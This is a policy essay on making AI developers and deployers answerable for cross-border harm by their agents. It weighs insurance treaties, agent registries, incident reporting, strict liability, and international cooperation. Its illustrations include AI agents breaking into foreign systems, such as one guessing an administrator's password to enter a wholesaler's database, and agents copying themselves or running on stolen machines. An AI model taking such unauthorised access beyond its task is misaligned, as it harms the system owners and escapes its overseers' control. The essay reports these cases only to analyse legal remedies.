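The Brazilian wholesaler has several problems. The Irish deployer has no staff or money in Brazil. The wholesaler may not know whose agent entered its database, and nobody had a duty to tell it. If it finds the deployer, it may have to prove carelessness from records that the deployer holds in Ireland. Researchers and governments have proposed a remedy for each problem, but several work mainly on companies that would have cooperated anyway.

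### Money in the country

South Korea and the EU already require some foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative. This makes it easier to deliver legal documents, which European regulators struggled to do with Clearview. But the representative doesn't usually have to pay for what the company did. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), for example, an English judge held that people can't sue a GDPR representative over the foreign company's violations. A stronger rule would make the company keep assets or insurance in the country and let victims claim against them directly.

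Shipping law already makes liability for oil spills enforceable across borders. Under a treaty that dates from 1969, a tanker's owner must pay for a spill even if nobody was careless, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. There are a few exceptions, such as acts of war. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil needs insurance, and victims can sue the insurer. They sue in the country where the pollution did its damage, because harm there is enough to give its courts jurisdiction, and the other member countries must enforce the judgment.

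A similar treaty for agents would solve most of the wholesaler's problems at once. Its main cost would be insurance premiums, which could be high because insurers have little experience with accidents involving agents. The premiums would burden a small deployer much more than OpenAI.

The bigger difficulty is checking who has insurance. A tanker has to enter a port, where officials can ask for its certificate, but the dentist's agent needed nobody's permission to connect to a computer in Brazil. Brazil could require insurance from companies that sell there, but the Irish deployer didn't. Ireland would have to require insurance covering harm anywhere in the world, much as the country where a tanker is registered issues its certificate.

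### Tracing an agent to its owner

Insurance doesn't help a victim who can't tell whose agent did the damage. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes registering agents much as governments register companies, so that anyone can find out whom to sue and where to serve legal papers. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, so a government could cut off a dangerous agent's income by revoking its registration. Hadfield proposes a similar register for the most advanced models and argues that it would cover foreign developers in practice, because commercial buyers in the country would face penalties for using an unregistered model.

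Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from an August 2026 workshop. Each agent would carry an identifier that works like a license plate. The identifier would mean little to a business that saw it, but a registry could trace it to a responsible person or company. A shop might ignore it for a small purchase, while a bank might ask for proof that the agent had authority to move a large sum. If the agent caused harm, the registry would disclose further details through legal process. The design could start with industry standards and doesn't need new legislation.

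The proposal's supporters acknowledge that a central registry could expose private information, that people might have to keep proving they aren't agents, and that agents can split, merge or copy themselves. Because of this last difficulty, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) treats identifying which AI caused a harm as the central problem of governing agents.

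A more basic objection is that an agent breaking into a system doesn't have to show an identifier. The dentist's agent could have presented one to open an account with the wholesaler, but it guessed an administrator's password instead. The agent in the Medicare breach didn't need an account either. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that registration would not stop an agent that copies itself from breaking into a device. It relies instead on other businesses refusing to sell such an agent computing power or data. That seems the right place to check, because a cloud company can ask for an identifier before it rents out a server, and so before any victim is involved. The check would miss an agent running on stolen machines.

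Registration would also leave the wholesaler with a cross-border problem if the registry were in Ireland and disclosed names only on an Irish court's order. To solve this, the registry would have to accept requests from foreign victims, at least for the name of the company responsible. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme in which owners who want the highest level of registration must post a bond. The register's information would also help insurers price the risk.

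Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei that would go further and let agents run companies, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July. The wholesaler could sue such a company, but the company might own nothing. Hadfield thinks agents with legal personality would need assets or insurance. Otherwise, the wholesaler could be worse off than it is now, because the Irish deployer could blame the break-in on a company that couldn't pay.

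### Telling the country that was harmed

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach four weeks after discovering it, through an email address meant for the public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) therefore makes mandatory reporting sound more settled than it is.

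An Australian law would also be hard to enforce against developers with no business in Australia. A treaty could instead require every developer to report to its own government, which would warn the affected country through an official contact agreed in advance. Countries already warn each other this way about nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 only after radiation had set off alarms in Sweden. Within five months, governments had negotiated a treaty under which a country must warn any others its accident may physically affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each country must also name a contact point.

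The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime has a similar network for police, with a contact in each member country available at all hours, so the American and Australian governments already had a channel in September 2026. But the Convention doesn't require a company to tell anyone that its agent has broken into a foreign computer.

Running such a channel would take little effort compared with finding the incidents to report, as OpenAI's search of its records showed. A duty to report whatever a company finds therefore gives the company a reason not to look. To avoid this, the law would have to both require developers to keep and search their agents' logs and reduce the penalty for those that report promptly.

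OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted more facts, which suggests that the deadline should run from when a company knows which system its agent entered. The first report could be two sentences long. It should go to a confidential contact, because a public notice about an unfixed flaw would help other attackers.

### Agents that work out which law applies

A deployer can reduce its legal uncertainty by limiting where its agent may act, but the dentist would miss some of the cheapest suppliers, and geographic limits are unreliable. The deployer could instead let the agent act anywhere and have it work out which country's law to follow.

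An agent acting across borders could follow the law of any of several places, including, according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects are. To choose among them, the agent could use location data, information about the user and any contracts that name a country's law. But the paper acknowledges that the choice also depends on the kind of decision and on where third parties are. It leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the final decision, and calls for tests of whether agents can choose accurately. Even an agent that picks the right country may have trouble with legal concepts such as intent, which lawmakers designed for people.

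Several countries can apply their laws to the same event, so there is often no single right answer about which one an agent should follow. A cautious developer might tell its agent to follow the strictest law that could apply. An agent writing a travel article for an American magazine might then leave out criticism of a foreign king because such criticism is a crime in his country.

Avoiding break-ins doesn't require this much legal research, because countries' rules against them are so similar. Such research would be more useful for tasks such as collecting personal data or ordering medicines, where the rules differ and a good lookup could prevent an honest mistake.

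### Liability without fault

Even when the law and the defendant are clear, a victim usually has to show that the company did something wrong. The law professor Gabriel Weil would remove that requirement for frontier AI through strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, both of which carry strict liability under American law.

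Strict liability would help the wholesaler because the wholesaler would no longer have to show which safeguards the deployer should have used, when the evidence on that is in the deployer's records. The wholesaler would still have to prove that the agent caused the damage. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to be careful before release, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents as the main attraction of liability in general.

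It would also remove a perverse incentive that Kolt (2026) found in American agency law. Under that law, a person's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control they have over the agent, so a company might escape liability by supervising its AI agent less.

*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that the American rule on dangerous activities covers only foreseeable harms. Foreseeability is less of an obstacle here than in the jurisdiction cases, because courts generally ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not the country where it would happen. After the incidents of 2026, a break-in by an agent should count as a foreseeable kind of harm.

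*Law at the Speed of AI* warns that companies may avoid using agents if they can't insure against strict liability. Some researchers also object to relying so heavily on lawsuits. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) responds to three who think lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, who fears that different liability rules in each American state would hurt small developers. Frazier's concern is even stronger internationally, where a deployer could face a different rule in each of sixty countries.

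A compromise on the Institute for Law & AI's website would make it easier for victims to establish that a company owed them a duty of care, while keeping foreseeability as a limit. Companies would face less of a change, but the wholesaler would still need the deployer's records to show that the deployer had been careless.

Weil's rule is better suited to cross-border break-ins because victims need less evidence from abroad. It would work best with compulsory insurance, since a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

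Strict civil liability would not have helped Australia to bring a criminal case, which requires proof of intention. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability criminal offences for developers that cover public harm and systemic risks. Convicting a company that took every reasonable precaution seems harsh, and other countries might be less willing to help with such a prosecution. The "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering is a better model because a careful company would have a defence.

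The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Experts told reporters that existing American law may not cover rogue agents, and members of Congress are drafting bills. Weil (2026), *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks the law needs to change before lawsuits can rein in rogue agents.

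### Regulation by the developer's home state

The government where a developer is based can inspect the developer's laboratory, demand its records and collect fines from it without another country's help. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about safety. If California wins an order for better safeguards, Australian websites will also be safer, without an Australian court being involved.

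But California's government answers to Californians, and it may care less about a hospital in Lyon than about jobs at home. Countries could address this by promising each other to police their own companies, as they have done for bribery. The United States made it a crime in 1977 for American companies to bribe foreign officials, and a 1997 treaty committed other wealthy countries to do the same. The members review one another's enforcement, which puts some pressure on those that do little. A similar treaty for agents would require each government to investigate harm that happened elsewhere. It would also depend on governments staying committed. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American bribery law, and it resumed four months later under narrower guidelines.

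Home-state courts could also do more for foreign victims. American judges may dismiss a case if they think a court abroad is much better placed to hear it, even when the defendant is American. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, a New York judge sent the victims' claims to India on condition that the company accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction. Legislators could make that condition compulsory for claims about AI agents and also require defendants to promise to pay any fair judgment. The wholesaler could then sue the American developer in its home courts in Brazil without proving targeting. The main objection is that more foreign plaintiffs would start cases in California just to obtain these promises.

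### A state's duty to prevent harm abroad

If a home state refuses to regulate its developers, other countries might argue that it is breaking international law. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, states arguably have a duty to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. The duty would cover harm to foreign governments, businesses and individuals, whether from malfunction or misuse.

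The idea dates back at least to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941. The tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must take appropriate care to prevent significant harm to the climate. It is less certain that the duty extends to computers. The British government said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule of this kind for cyberspace.

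Just Security also objects that an agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, while agents can be unpredictable. The attribution objection is weaker than it looks, because Canada was responsible for failing to control the smelter even though the government did not own it. The same reasoning could apply to a laboratory in San Francisco.

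Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on when it happened. Before the summer of 2026, the American government could plausibly have said it didn't expect OpenAI's test agents to break into foreign websites. That summer's break-ins made this much harder to argue.

In practice, Australia would have difficulty finding a court to hear its claim. Canada had agreed to the arbitration, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Australia could still use the argument in negotiations, but it would have to accept the same duty for agents that Australian companies run and supervise them more closely than it does now.

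### What antitrust agencies built

The sixty countries in the hospital chain example face the opposite problem, because too many governments could act at once. Antitrust agencies have dealt with this for decades, since one cartel or merger can affect dozens of countries. In 1991 the United States and the European Commission agreed to notify each other of cases that affected the other's important interests, share information and coordinate investigations.

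They also agreed on "positive comity", under which one side can ask the other to act against harmful conduct in the other's territory. This would work well for cases involving agents. Brazil could send its evidence to Ireland and ask the authorities there to investigate the deployer, instead of imposing a fine that nobody will collect. Ireland would bear the cost, mostly for the benefit of people abroad.

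Formal requests have been rare and slow. In 1997 the US Justice Department asked the Commission to investigate whether European airlines were unfairly favoring Amadeus, a reservation system they partly owned, over its American rival Sabre. The Commission closed the case in 2000, after Air France promised to treat Sabre equally. If a request about a faulty agent also took three years, many more wholesalers could lose their databases in the meantime.

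The agency that receives a request can also refuse it. EU privacy law has a stronger system, but only its members can vote, so Brazil would have no vote. The Irish regulator leads most cases against companies with their European headquarters in Ireland, but regulators in other member countries can object and, if necessary, outvote it. In 2023 the other regulators made the Irish regulator fine Meta €1.2 billion after it had proposed no fine.

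Much of the everyday cooperation in antitrust is less formal. In 2001, agencies from 14 jurisdictions founded the International Competition Network, which now has more than 130 members. Its members agree on recommended practices, which aren't binding, but many have changed their merger rules to match. AI regulators could start the same way by agreeing on a single incident form, so that a company wouldn't have to write sixty different reports during an emergency.

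Leniency programmes have probably done the most to expose cartels. Since 1993, the first cartel member to confess to the US Justice Department has been able to escape prosecution, usually along with its executives. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, and dozens of countries adopted similar programmes. Companies that confessed in several jurisdictions often let the agencies discuss the evidence with each other, which helped the agencies raid offices in different countries on the same day.

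| What helped antitrust agencies | The position for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most countries prohibit price-fixing | Most prohibit computer break-ins, but rules on testing and reporting vary widely |
| Established agencies with strong powers | Several regulators are new, and Australia's doesn't exist yet |
| Merging companies need approval, so they let agencies share their files | Developers usually need no approval to test an agent |
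| Heavy penalties make it worthwhile to confess | It is often unclear whether any penalty applies |
| Cartel members fear that another member will confess first | The company that ran the agent may be the only one that knows |
| The main agencies were in friendly countries | The leading developers are in the United States and China |

AI regulators therefore have a good basis for cooperating on break-ins, where their laws are similar, but a poor one for copying the leniency offered to cartel members. OpenAI would have little reason to confess in return for leniency if the possible fine is small and the prosecution would probably fail. Larger penalties would help, and so would rewards for employees who report incidents their company has hidden. A company would then have to worry about someone else reporting first, as a cartel member does. It would also need leniency in every country that could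 punish it, because otherwise a confession in Australia might lead to charges in Japan.

### Cooperation in December 2026

The most prominent new arrangement is between the United States and China. At a September summit in Washington, they set up a dialogue on AI that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to statements from both sides in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

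US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). On 12 November, the US and China were still developing it and intended it to cover incidents involving each country's models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the channel was working.

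If an American company's agent broke into a power company's network in Shanghai, Washington could use such a channel to tell Beijing that it was an accident before anyone mistook it for an attack by the American government. But Washington can only pass on what it knows, and a developer may not notice a breach for weeks. The plans the two governments have described don't require companies to report anything or compensate anyone, and don't include third countries such as Australia.

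Wider cooperation consists mostly of research and discussion. Just Security describes a United Nations panel of 40 experts that will assess the scientific evidence on AI, a UN forum on how to govern it, and a network of national AI safety institutes. None of these can order a company to hand over its logs.

Australia is also trying to work directly with the developers. PM&C recommends exchanging staff with them and cooperating with a taskforce that OpenAI has set up for Australia. This may well produce faster warnings than a treaty would. But until Australia has a reporting law, its government will depend on the goodwill of companies that it may later want to punish.
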